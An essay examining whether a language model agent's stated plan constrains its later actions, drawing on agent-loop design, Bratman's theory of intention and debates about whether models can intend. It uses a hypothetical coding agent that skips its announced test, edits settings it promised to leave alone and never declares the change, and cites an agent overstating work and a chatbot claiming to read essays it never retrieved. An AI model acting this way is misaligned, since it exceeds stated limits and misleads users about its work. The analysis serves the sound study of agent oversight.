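# Whether a Language Model Agent's Stated Plan Is a Commitment That Constrains It

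## What a stated plan is and what could make it a commitment

A language model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it take actions and showing it the results. People use such agents to write software, browse the web and operate computers. Before acting, an agent often writes out what it is going to do, and this text is its stated plan. When a colleague says something similar at the start of a job, it suggests that she has made up her mind, will stick to the plan unless something comes up, and will mention it if something does. Anyone who approves an agent's plan and then turns to other work needs to know how much of this is also true of the agent.

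Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent says it will reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, run the tests and leave the database settings alone. It then skips the test, patches the code and edits the database settings. This example is hypothetical, but researchers have documented similar behaviour. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise things their set-up gives them no means of doing. It cites other work from the same year on agents that agree to procedural instructions and then break them, and on agents that overstate what they have finished.

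### How the agent loop works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive, and converts it into tokens, integers that each stand for a piece of text. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and these are converted back into text. The result is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the program to do something, such as list the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single user request.

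The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one query, counting both input and output. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the limit as one million tokens for most of the company's current models. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that normally comes from the developer, is usually near the top of the prompt. Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. The user may see all of it, a summary, or none of it.

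*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the pattern of reasoning, acting and observing its usual name. In its notation, the agent at step $t$ has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the record of its observations and actions so far, and picks its next action from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. The paper adds the space of language $L$ to the set of possible actions $A$, so writing a sentence also counts as an action. Such a sentence, called a thought $\hat{a}_t$, changes nothing outside the agent and brings back no observation. It only extends the context to $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. Plans are among the thoughts the paper lists, along with arithmetic, notes on progress and facts drawn from a search result.

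On this account, a stated plan can affect a later action only as part of the text from which the model picks its next move. There is some evidence that such text affects what agents do. Yao and colleagues report that a person can correct an agent mid-run by editing its thoughts, and that agents that wrote thoughts did slightly better than agents that only acted (60.9 against 58.9 per cent on a fact-checking test, and 27.4 against 25.7 per cent on a question-answering test). The thoughts were not all plans, so these gains do not isolate the effect of planning. The formula also gives a plan no special status over other text in the context, such as a later error message.

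The model keeps nothing between queries. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole conversation every time. Providers store computations for the repeated part, which saves time and money but gives the model no additional information. A person who decides in the morning to run the tests can still intend to in the afternoon without reading a note, but an agent's decision persists only if the program includes its wording in later queries.

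When a conversation outgrows the context window, the program compacts it, replacing the record with something shorter. In Codex the replacement includes an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the earlier conversation. A plan is therefore not always stored as text that a person can read, though in most other cases it is. The coding agent's line about the database settings may have been left out of a summary, or the context may have grown so long that the model made little use of the line. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows.

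### Where a plan can stand

Where an agent writes its plan affects how long the plan lasts and who can rely on it. A plan in the private reasoning trace may be short-lived. With Anthropic's models, the reasoning goes back to the model along with the results of its tool calls, so it can guide a whole run of actions. When the user sends another message, older models lose the earlier reasoning, while recent ones keep it by default. On an older model, a plan that appeared only in the reasoning could therefore disappear when the user typed "go on".

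Writing the plan down in a separate place makes it last longer. Codex has a built-in tool for updating a task plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode, which Ronacher (2025) examined in *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?* He found that the plan is an ordinary text file with no further structure, which the agent writes during planning and reads back from disk when it starts work. Files can also outlive the session, which may be necessary because each new session "begins with no memory of what came before" (Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat). Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a folder of files that the agent can create, read, change and delete, so it can rewrite its old plan as easily as it can read it.

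A plan can also be a message to the user. Claude Code ends its planning stage by showing the plan and asking for approval, and the user may edit the text first. Ronacher found in December 2025 that only the wording of the prompt kept the agent from changing code before approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now describes a block on edits, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions, and xAI documents a similar block in its own coding agent. The block makes the agent wait for approval but does not make it follow the plan. Once the user approves, the agent can start editing, either with the user checking each edit or with fewer checks. A reviewer might catch the change to the database settings, but the sentence in the plan does not block it.

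Finally, an agent can announce its plan to another agent. An engineer at Anthropic built a system in which one agent wrote software and another tested it. Before each stretch of work, the builder proposed what it would make and how to verify it. The tester reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on what the engineer called a sprint contract. One contract had 27 criteria. The tester then tried out the running program, and work that fell below a fixed threshold went back to the builder.

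In all these places the agent writes the plan. A plan can also be given, meaning that someone else puts it in the agent's instructions. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, study the plan that coding agents commonly find in their system prompt, which is to locate the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. They call this plan "only *advisory*" because nothing makes the model's next step conform to it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, instead study plans that the agent writes itself.

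For a model without memory, a plan it wrote and a plan it was given are more alike than they would be for a person. In one of the set-ups that Oota and colleagues tested, a model writes a plan and the program then hands it to the same model as input for the work. The model reads this plan as text, just as it would read someone else's. Authorship still matters to an observer, because a plan the agent was given is no evidence of what it was inclined to do. The label on the text can also matter. Codex marks each message with a role that indicates how much weight its content should have, and system messages rank highest and the agent's own messages lowest. A developer's plan in the system prompt therefore outranks a plan the agent has stated to its user, whereas one might expect a person to give her own decision more weight.

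### Four kinds of commitment

Researchers use "commitment" in several senses. *Empty Commitments* traces the word through older work on software agents, where it first meant an agent's persistence in its own intentions and later a relation between one agent and another. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), it means how much of a plan an agent carries out before planning again. Carrying out more of the plan risks failed actions when an assumption proves wrong, while carrying out less requires more queries to the model. An agent could be strongly committed in any one of these senses and weakly in the others, so it helps to specify which is meant.

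A commitment is psychological when the agent is settled on the act. The philosopher Michael Bratman built his theory of intention around states of this kind. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) looks for something comparable within single decisions by tracking which action the model favours during its reasoning trace. The preference changed six times on average before settling, typically around the middle of the trace. Even when the model's confidence in its current choice was above 0.9, the chance of at least one more switch was about 9 per cent. This kind of settledness comes in degrees and concerns the next action. A plan has to meet a much stricter requirement, because it must hold over many queries.

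An agent makes a strategic commitment by changing its external circumstances in advance so that departing from the plan is impossible or carries a penalty. A person does this by paying a deposit or giving a friend the car keys before a party. The coding agent could have done it by giving up its access to the database before starting. Telling the user that it would leave the settings alone neither prevented it from changing them nor added a penalty for doing so.

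With a programmed commitment, software holds the agent to the plan. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) warns that a model can fail to follow a written rule in a long session, in an ambiguous situation or when a file it reads contains hostile instructions, and recommends permissions and hooks for anything that must not happen. A hook is a handler that the program triggers at a fixed point, such as before every tool call, and it can refuse the call. A hook that refused writes to the settings file would have stopped the edit regardless of what the model intended.

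Making an agent do something is harder than stopping it. A hook can keep the agent from finishing until the tests pass, though Claude Code overrides the hook after eight refusals in a row, according to Anthropic's guide. Even a hook that was never overridden wouldn't ensure that the agent wrote the test it announced, because the existing tests can pass without it. Oota and colleagues go further by using the plan's declared type to choose the program that runs it. In their fixed-plan version, the program takes the agent through the steps without replanning. This ensures the order of the work but not its quality, since the program can also execute a bad plan.

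A commitment can be both strategic and programmed. Claude Code can write hooks on request, so an agent could in principle commit itself by writing the hook that later stops it from editing the settings. If the user had written the same hook, the agent would be just as unable to make the edit, but it would not have committed itself to anything.

An owed commitment is one that someone is entitled to have performed. If the user went home because the agent had said the settings were safe, she may have a complaint, regardless of how settled the agent was or what any hook allowed. The promises in *Empty Commitments* show how far an owed commitment can differ from the other kinds, because the agent lacks the means to do what it says, however firmly it intends to. Whether an agent can owe anything, or whether the company that runs it is responsible instead, is a moral and legal question that can't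 be answered by measuring how often agents follow their plans.

### Three readings of the same plan

If the coding agent's message expressed an intention, it reported what the agent had settled on doing, and that state, or the text standing in for it, was supposed to guide what the agent did next. The skipped test and the edit then need an explanation. The agent may have discovered that the bug was in the database settings, which would have given it a reason to change course. Openly changing the plan would have been a revision, and the new plan would then be the one to follow, whereas departing from the plan without openly changing it is drift.

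Someone who reads the message as cheap talk has less to explain, because sending it bound no one and changed no one's payoffs. The agent got its approval and then did what it would have done anyway. Cheap talk can be true and even useful, particularly when both sides want the same outcome, but the user was not justified in relying on it without another reason to think the agent would do as it said.

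The remaining possibility is that the plan is a rationalization. The model would already have been going to make a quick patch, perhaps because training had made that its habit, and would have listed the steps expected of a proper bug fix. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* gives some support for this, since it reports that a substantial part of the reasoning comes after the choice of action has settled. But text written after a choice may still be useful, for example to check the choice or prepare the next step.

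A log of what the agent wrote and did is compatible with all of these accounts, and the accounts are compatible with each other because they concern different things. Calling a plan a rationalization is a claim about where it came from. Calling it cheap talk is a claim about what sending the message changed for the parties, and calling it an intention is a claim about what the plan does afterwards. A plan can be both cheap talk and an intention, for example when an agent tells its user exactly what it is settled on doing and sending the message itself changes nothing for either of them.

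A plan can begin as a rationalization and still govern what the model does later. Suppose the model had chosen the patch before it wrote the plan, and added the other steps to make the patch look like part of an orderly job. Twenty tool calls later, with the patch in place, the model chooses its next action with "run the tests" still in its context. If it runs the tests, and would have stopped without that line, the plan governed that step. The line about the database settings may have had no effect in the same run.

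## Intention as a plan state

Someone who decides in the morning to run the tests in the afternoon will usually keep the afternoon free, find out what the tests need, and then run them without reconsidering. Michael Bratman built his theory of intention around these effects, first in papers from the early 1980s, including *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), and then in a book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He was writing about people, but he described an intention largely by its effects on a person's later thinking and actions, so his account also indicates what the coding agent's line about running the tests would have to do to work as an intention.

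### Why intention is not belief plus desire

Many philosophers at the time explained intention in terms of desire and belief. On their view, a man who raises his arm to signal for a cab wants to signal for one, believes that raising his arm will do so, and raises it because of that desire and belief. In a later paper, *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman called this a "glue theory", because on this view the intention is only the connection between the desire, the belief and the action. An intention to fly home on Sunday would then be a more complicated set of desires and beliefs about Sunday.

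Bratman objected that people sometimes settle on one of several options they find equally attractive. Suppose a driver has two equally good routes home and picks one. She wants the same things as before and thinks no better of the route she picked. Yet she will now turn one way at the junction, and she may already have told her husband which shop she can stop at. Her earlier desires and beliefs don't explain the change.

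Desires also influence conduct less than intentions do. In a 1990 passage that Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) quote in their lecture slides on software agents, Bratman says that his desire to play basketball this afternoon is "merely a potential influencer of my conduct" and must compete with his other desires. Once he intends to play, he normally stops weighing the pros and cons and plays when the afternoon comes. Desires can also reasonably conflict. He can want to play basketball and finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but he would be making a mistake if he intended to do both.

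A defender of the reduction could say that the driver did acquire a new belief, that she will take the first route, a reply that leads to a theory discussed below. Bratman called his 1984 argument indirect. He set out what a theory would look like if it treated intentions as distinct states, and took the plausibility of the result as evidence against the reduction. A more radical critic would reject both sides. *Disjunctivism about Intending* argues that someone who acts with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally or failing in an attempt to, and that the two cases share no state of intention. If that is right, there is no inner plan state to look for in anyone. People who have settled a question would still differ visibly from people who haven't, though, and Bratman's theory describes that difference in more detail than its rivals do.

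### What plans do

Earlier philosophers had mostly begun with intentional action and worked back to the state of mind. Bratman began with intentions for the future and asked why people form them instead of deciding everything when the time comes. One reason is that deliberation takes time and effort, so deciding early lets careful thought shape what a person does later, when she may have no time to think. The other is that deciding early helps people coordinate their plans. Someone who has settled on Sunday's flight can arrange the rest of her weekend around it, and her husband can arrange to meet her.

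The word "plan" can refer to an abstract structure, such as a list of what to do in which circumstances, or to a person's state of having adopted one. Bratman uses it for the state. A stated plan is a text that describes the structure, and it can exist without anyone having adopted the plan, as a recipe in a cookbook can.

Plans in Bratman's sense are partial, so a person can decide to fly to San Francisco on Sunday without deciding when to leave the hotel. They are also hierarchical, with smaller plans about means inside larger plans about ends. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, gives the example of a trip to Japan, which requires checking a schedule, buying tickets and booking a hotel, in a sensible order but not all on the same day. He quotes Bratman's description of plans as "intentions writ large" and complains that Bratman moves too freely between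 plans and intentions, since an intention to have a glass of wine may involve no smaller plans.

Bratman used the flight to show how a plan shapes further thinking. Once he intends to fly on Sunday evening, he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He rules out the afternoon limousine because he also plans to see an old friend that afternoon. That leaves a cab or a bus after the visit, and only then does he weigh speed and convenience against cost. His plans thus give him a problem to solve and rule out some of the options, and his desires and beliefs settle the choice among the rest. Bratman calls this ruling out of options a filter of admissibility. When it is time to leave, his intention also controls what he does, in that he will at least try to take the cab.

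The filter interested computer scientists because it reduces how much an agent has to reason. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) presents a design for the reasoning component of an artificial agent, in which a major role of plans is to limit further reasoning.

An intention also has to last. In *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, Brozzo (2021) describes someone who decides on Monday to swim the English Channel on Tuesday. Her intention can't end when she enters the water, because without it she would have no reason to keep swimming and would climb into her friends' boat. Brozzo concludes that the same intention can organise the planning and then sustain the action, contrary to the common view that a second kind of intention takes over when the action begins. Likewise, if a job takes an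 agent twenty tool calls, the plan would have to keep guiding the agent after the first call.

### The norms

Bratman holds that a person can be criticized as irrational if her intentions don't meet certain standards. Let $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ be statements that she does each thing she intends, let $B$ be everything she believes, and let $\Diamond$ mean "it is possible that".

Her intentions are *weakly consistent* if they could all belong to one plan that is possible to carry out:

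$$\Diamond(A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge A_n)$$

Someone who intends both to stay home all Saturday evening and to go dancing in town that evening breaks this norm, whatever else she believes.

They are *strongly consistent* if she could carry out the whole plan while all her beliefs were true:

$$\Diamond(A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge A_n \wedge B)$$

Playing basketball today and finishing the paper today are compatible in themselves, but Bratman believes he has time for only one, so he would break the norm by intending both. The norm requires that what he intends be possible given his beliefs, but it doesn't require him to believe that he will succeed.

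*Means-end coherence* is a norm about gaps in a plan. If a person intends an end and believes she will achieve it only if she settles on some means now, she should settle on the means or give up the end. Until then, her plan can remain partial. If she intends to catch a flight on Sunday evening, she can reasonably have no idea on Wednesday how she will get to the airport. She breaks the norm if, on Sunday, she still intends to catch the flight and knows she must leave immediately, but hasn't decided how to get there.

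*Stability* is the norm that she should not reopen a settled question without good reason. A traveller who reconsiders her flight every hour, though nothing has changed, breaks this norm and can hardly make any other arrangements for the weekend. Stability comes in degrees. Makowski quotes a passage from the 1987 book in which one person reconsiders at the slightest surprise and another only for something as extreme as an earthquake. It is hard to say how much stability is reasonable, and the question has led to philosophical puzzles, such as one about intending to drink a toxin, and to formal models of persistence.

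Bratman qualifies the consistency norms with "other things equal" and bases them on the purpose of plans. If a person's intentions can't all be carried out together, they are a poor guide for anyone trying to coordinate with her, including herself later in the day. For the same reason, he thinks that if it is rational to intend one thing and rational to intend another, it should not be irrational to intend both.

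### The two video games

Bratman used three versions of a video game to argue against what he calls the Simple View, which holds that a person must intend to do something in order to do it intentionally. If the Simple View were true, we could infer people's intentions from what they do intentionally.

In the first, he guides a missile towards a target. The game is difficult and he doubts that he will succeed, but he hits the target through skill, in the way he was trying to. He therefore hits it intentionally. The Simple View implies that he intended to hit it, and so far this seems acceptable, since nothing he believes rules out a hit.

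In the second case, he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hit target 1 intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. He was trying just as hard and as skilfully to hit target 2, so he must have intended to hit that as well.

In the third version, the games are linked so that both machines shut down if both targets are about to be hit. The player knows this but plays both anyway, because having two chances of a reward is worth the small risk of a shutdown. Again he hits target 1 through skill. If the Simple View is true, he intended to hit target 1 and, by symmetry, target 2, while knowing that he couldn't hit both. His intentions would then not be strongly consistent, and he would be irrational. But playing both games is not irrational. Bratman concludes that the player didn't have both intentions and that the Simple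 View is false.

A defender of the Simple View could reply that the consistency requirement applies only to intentions for the future. Bratman answers that playing the games might be part of the player's plan for the day, and that nobody thinks consistency matters less for beliefs about the present than for beliefs about tomorrow. Another reply is that the player intentionally hit one of the two targets, but did not intentionally hit target 1 in particular. That would be true of someone who shot at a single target without knowing which it was. In Bratman's case, the player guides each hand separately by its own target, and he stops trying to hit target 1 because he sees that he has hit it.

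The hardest reply to answer is that the reward gives the player a good reason to have both intentions, so the inconsistency is excusable. Bratman says the player needs only to try to hit each target, which doesn't require intending to hit each. Trying to do something looks like the plainest sign of intending to do it, but Bratman answers that intentions have other roles that distinguish them from trying. If the player really intended to hit target 1, he would rule out plans incompatible with hitting it, and he doesn't. This answer works only if one already accepts that role in planning determines what someone intends, which is why the example persuades some philosophers and not others. *Consistency Among Intentions and the 'Simple View'* (1996) rejects the argument but agrees, on other grounds, that the Simple View is probably false.

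In place of the Simple View, Bratman distinguishes what a person intends from the *motivational potential* of the intention, which covers everything the person could do intentionally while carrying it out. Suppose a marathon runner knows that the race will wear down his sneakers, which are a family heirloom, and notices this as he runs. Bratman thinks that he wears them down intentionally. But the runner doesn't look for ways to wear them down or check his progress, whereas he does work out how to get to the track by nine. Bratman explains that people classify actions as intentional partly to hold each other responsible, but attribute intentions in order to explain and predict what someone will do.

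An agent's plan is hard to infer from a log of its actions. If a coding agent edited the database settings while fixing a bug, the edit might have been unplanned, a means it adopted partway through, or a step it planned from the start. To tell which, one would have to know whether the agent had looked for ways to make the edit and what it had ruled out in order to make it.

### Why the norms bind

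Someone who intends to play basketball and finish the paper when they can't do both is clearly making a mistake, but philosophers disagree about what kind of mistake it is.

Gilbert Harman argued in the 1970s that to intend something is partly to believe that one will do it. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya have defended related views, and the resulting account of the norms is called cognitivism. If Bratman's two intentions include the beliefs that he will play and that he will finish the paper, then they contradict his belief that he can't do both, and his error is an ordinary inconsistency among beliefs. The same approach explains means-end coherence. A traveller who intends to fly believes that she will fly. If she also believes that she won't fly unless she decides to take a cab, and that she hasn't decided to and won't decide to, her beliefs conflict. According to a review in Notre Dame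 Philosophical Reviews of Bratman's 2018 essays, cognitivists accept that there is a requirement but deny that it is "properly practical".

Cognitivism relies on a norm that everyone already accepts, that beliefs should be consistent. Its weak point is the claim that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it. Bratman imagines that he intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home, but knows that once he is on his bike he tends to go into "automatic pilot". He has no belief either way about whether he will stop, but stopping is still his plan.

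One could weaken the requirement so that he only has to think he is more likely than not to stop. Bratman raised a problem for this while discussing a similar proposal based on Paul Grice's work. Suppose a person has two independent errands and thinks each has a 60 per cent chance of getting done. The chance that both get done is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. She could then rationally intend to do each errand but not to do both, and her intentions would no longer combine into a plan.

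Bratman also used cases in which people are wrong about their own intentions. A traveller may intend to catch a flight and mistakenly believe that he has already decided to take a cab to the airport. His beliefs are consistent with one another, but he has not settled on a way to get there, so he violates means-end coherence. A cognitivist can answer that being wrong about one's own mind is also a fault in one's beliefs, but that fault is different from the means-end incoherence that needed explaining.

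Bratman first defended the norms on practical grounds, arguing that people who follow them coordinate better and get more of what they want. This is a good argument for having the habit, but a weaker one for following a norm on a particular occasion when breaking it would do no harm. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) he asks why these are norms of rationality at all, and whether a planning agent who reflected on them would keep them. His answer, developed there and in his 2016 lectures, *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, is based on self-governance.

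A person governs herself when her conduct comes from where she stands on the question of what to do. If she intends two things she knows are incompatible, she has no clear stand. Governing herself over time also requires her plans on Monday to connect with what she does on Tuesday, so someone who keeps dropping her plans for no reason governs herself at best from moment to moment. Bratman argues that a person who can govern herself has a reason to do so, which also gives her a reason to follow the norms in the particular case as well as in general. The argument depends on how much self-governance matters, and someone content to drift may not see why her plans should connect with what she does later.

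Sceptics think there are no such norms to explain. Joseph Raz called instrumental rationality a myth. On his account, a person who doesn't take the means to a worthwhile end is failing to respond to the reasons for that end, or is not functioning well as a reasoner, but she breaks no separate requirement. Niko Kolodny made a similar case about consistency. He argued that when two of a person's intentions conflict, she has no good reason for at least one of them, and this explains her error without a separate requirement to be consistent.

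Ties are awkward for Kolodny's view. If two restaurants are equally good, a person has enough reason to intend to eat at either, but it would be a mistake for her to intend to have dinner at both. Kolodny can say that once she is going to eat at one, there is no point in intending to eat at the other. This reply covers many cases, but it is less convincing when she is equally set on both and it is not yet true that she will go to either.

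Another dispute is whether an intention is itself a reason to act. Suppose the reasons for and against doing something are evenly balanced, and a person decides to do it. If her intention counts as a further reason, it tips the balance, and she now ought to do it. It seems implausible that merely deciding could make this so. Bratman raised this *bootstrapping objection* in his 1987 book, and John Broome developed it.

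Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, describes two views that face the objection. Schroeder and Korsgaard hold that intending an end gives a person a reason to take the means. Scanlon and Chang think the intention makes a difference only when she has sufficient but not conclusive reason for each of several options. Bratman and Broome reject both views for allowing bootstrapping, and Brunero offers a new version of the objection against both. Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, argues that every version fails as an argument against the view that mental attitudes can be reasons. Bratman later allowed that an existing intention can sometimes give a reason to take the means.

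The norms can survive even if the objection is sound. Means-end coherence requires a person only to take the means or drop the end, so someone who intends to poison her neighbour can satisfy it by giving up the intention. Bratman adds that intentions provide "framework reasons", which affect which options are relevant and admissible but aren't weighed alongside the merits of each option. If the coding agent had written that it would change the database settings, that would have given it a reason to find out where the settings were. The plan would not have made changing them a good idea, and citing it would not have been an adequate answer to a user who asked why the agent had changed them.

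### An objection from reinforcement learning

In Bratman's account, a person deliberates about ends, forms an intention, and then works out the means. David Barack and Daniel Burnston challenge this order in *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a paper on the July programme of the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP). They draw on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the value of actions from their outcomes. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns how likely each action is to lead from one state of its environment to another, and it plans by simulating sequences of actions.

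The experiments that they discuss involve choices in stages. The value of a first choice $a$ in a two-stage task can be written as

$$Q(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, \max_{a'} r(s, a')$$

where $P(s \mid a)$ is the chance that $a$ leads to situation $s$, and $r(s, a')$ is the expected reward for a second choice $a'$ made there. Suppose that going left leads to a room with a reward of 10 seven times in ten, and otherwise to an empty room, while going right has the opposite odds. Left is then worth 7 and right is worth 3. To find this out, the agent has already had to work out what it would do in each room. Barack and Burnston infer that planning is itself a form of deliberation, that an agent selects means and ends together, and that an intention is formed at best at the same time as the plan. They think this holds at every scale, from deciding to get a drink to choosing the angle of one's arm.

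People do often think about means before they commit to an end. Most people consider the fare before deciding on a trip to Japan, for example. But Bratman's traveller still has details to work out after he has settled on the flight, because he didn't simulate every detail of Sunday in advance and had no need to. The limits on deliberation that led Bratman to partial plans also apply to simulation.

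Reinforcement learning raises the further worry that an agent might not need a settled state at all. It could choose afresh at every step, and as long as the rewards stayed the same, its choices would look like the execution of a plan. Some computational accounts explain long projects this way. This is a real possibility for a language model agent, since the model picks each action in a new query. The agent might run the tests every time because training has made that a habit, whatever it had written beforehand.

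### Five tests for a stated plan

Bratman's theory can be turned into five tests of whether a stated plan functions as an intention. The tests are an interpretation of his theory, adapted to plans that exist as text, and he did not propose them. Bridewell (2022) set a precedent in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* by recommending that artificial systems be evaluated against a list of the things that intentions do for people. The tests rely on how people with settled intentions tend to behave. Cognitivists and sceptics can both accept this basis, so the tests don't depend on who is right about why the norms bind.

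The test of **control** is whether the agent at least tries to act on the plan when the time comes. An agent that starts the tests and finds the test program broken has still acted on its plan. The coding agent said it would reproduce the bug with a test but never tried to, and it edited settings it had said it would leave alone. It did patch the code, but almost any agent asked to fix a bug would have done that.

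**Dependence** requires that a different plan would have led to different acts. To test this, one can run the agent many times from the same point, changing only the plan, since a single run could differ by chance. For example, one could delete the line about the database settings from the plan in half of the runs and compare how often the agent edited the settings in each half. If the rates were the same, the line had no effect. This test also distinguishes a working plan from a stable habit. However, an agent may take an obvious step regardless of its plan, just as a person who intends to have lunch would probably have had lunch anyway. Such a result is only weak evidence against the plan as a whole, so it is better to vary steps that the agent could easily have either taken or skipped.

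The airport case suggests a test of filtering. The plan should exclude rival options and prompt a search for means. The coding agent said it would leave the settings alone, so it should have passed over any repair that involved changing them, even a quicker one. If it had compared such a repair with the others purely on speed, the plan would not have been working as a filter, even if the agent had ended up choosing a repair that left the settings alone. The agent also said it would reproduce the bug, which should have led it to look for the project's existing tests and for an input that triggered the fault. An agent that makes no effort to find the means to something probably isn't aiming at it, as with the runner and his sneakers.

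**Stability** requires that the plan survive minor temptation but yield to relevant news. If the agent came across a database setting that would hide the bug's symptoms, it should have left the setting alone. If it discovered that the bug was in the database settings, it should have reconsidered, because leaving them alone no longer served a purpose. The log in the example doesn't show which of these happened, so we can't tell from the edit alone whether the agent failed the test. We would have to present it with each kind of discovery and see whether it responded differently. It would fail if it edited the settings in both cases, which would be fickle, or in neither, which would be rigid.

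The last test is **correction**, meaning whether the agent repairs or declares its departures from the plan. Bratman says that people who notice an inconsistency among their intentions generally try to remove it. Bridewell adds that intending involves monitoring one's progress, so a driver who finds the usual road blocked looks for another, and a robot that can't open a door should find another way or ask for help. The coding agent could have repaired its first lapse by going back to write the test. It could have declared the second by telling the user that the fault was in the settings and that it now proposed to change them, which would have been a revision. It did neither, so its departures from the plan were drift.

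The requirement to declare a change comes from the social side of the theory. A person who privately decides to take the bus instead of a cab doesn't have to tell anyone. But if her husband is waiting at the taxi rank, they can no longer use the plan to coordinate unless she tells him. Similarly, a user who has read an agent's plan and gone off to do something else needs to be told if the agent changes it.

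An agent can pass some of these tests and fail others, and the pattern helps to show what keeps it to the plan. In the fixed-plan set-up of Oota and colleagues, the program makes the agent follow a list of steps. This agent will do well on control, and also on dependence, because a different list would produce a different run. But if the second step turns up information that makes the third pointless, the program will go on to the third anyway. The agent's steadiness is then due to the program, and a person who behaved this way would seem to have stopped thinking about the plan's purpose.

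## Whether a language model agent can have intentions

The five tests are meant to detect the effects of a settled state. Some philosophers doubt that a language model agent could have such a state, while others think ordinary coding agents already have one, or something close enough. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which experiments alone are unlikely to end. But most of the arguments also depend on a premise about how these systems work, which researchers can check.

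### Arguments that models lack intentions

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue that chatbots "may well lack" the desires and intentions behind human speech. On Bratman's account, an intention commits a person to a course of action and rules out some of her later options. Stone and Stojnić say chatbots choose differently. Developers train them by reinforcement learning to produce text that scores well on a reward model, a program that estimates which outputs human raters would prefer. A system that always chooses the best-scoring output has no need to commit to anything.

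The premise about commitment comes from Bratman. The premise about how chatbots choose is weaker, because it mainly describes training. A trained model normally samples from its learned probabilities without using the reward model. If training rewarded sticking to a plan on long tasks, it could have produced a model that sticks to plans. So the argument shows that commitment is not guaranteed, but it does not show that commitment is absent.

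Stone and Stojnić discuss systems with additional "agentic" processing in a footnote. They allow that the extra text may constrain the model's choices, but say it doesn't help the model recognise what the user needs to know. This is a fair answer about communicative intentions, which in Paul Grice's theory are intentions to change a hearer's mind by getting her to recognise that intention. But an intention to run the tests needs no hearer, and a large part of its function is to constrain later choices.

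Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that text has literal meaning only if the right kinds of intention lie behind it, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the coding agent's line about the database settings was not even a false statement about what it would do. Stone and Stojnić reject the premise about meaning. They imagine a doctor who accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse then tests the patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed instructions, though the doctor never meant to give her any. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe another way a model's text could have meaning without intentions. It could inherit its meaning from human writing,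 much as a photocopy does, though they argue that this view has trouble when the text refers to something new. A stated plan can therefore mean what it seems to mean, and turn out false, even if no intention lies behind it.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite view, which Stone and Stojnić quote, that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They start from its ability to answer questions and make suggestions, and think philosophers should be slow to doubt that it has the beliefs and desires observers naturally attribute to it. One of Stone and Stojnić's examples shows the risk of accepting these attributions. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays for a literary agent, and asked how it would know which were strongest. "I'll know by reading them", it replied. It then praised an essay it had not retrieved and quoted lines she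 had not written. Cappelen and Dever could answer that people also announce things they never do, and nobody infers from this that people have no intentions. But the exchange does show that a fluent statement of a plan is poor evidence that the speaker has that plan.

### Models of people who have intentions

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, takes a position between these. People wrote most of the text that models learn from, and they usually had some purpose in writing it. He describes the process in three steps:

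$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

A writer forms an intention based on her beliefs and desires, then produces text. In training, the model receives only the text. Andreas argues that a model that predicts this text well will sometimes infer a rough version of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that what it infers then shapes the text it generates, as a person's intentions shape what she says.

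He illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single, unidentified author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A probe that read the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article correctly identified the author's type 98 per cent of the time. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, it generated that type's propositions 89 per cent of the time.

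The network as a whole had no coherent view of the toy world, because its articles contradicted one another. Andreas says it was clearly not an agent, though it could be made to write like one. Representing an intention is not enough to have it, since a novelist represents her characters' intentions without sharing them. Andreas's criterion is that the representation has the right effect on what the model does.

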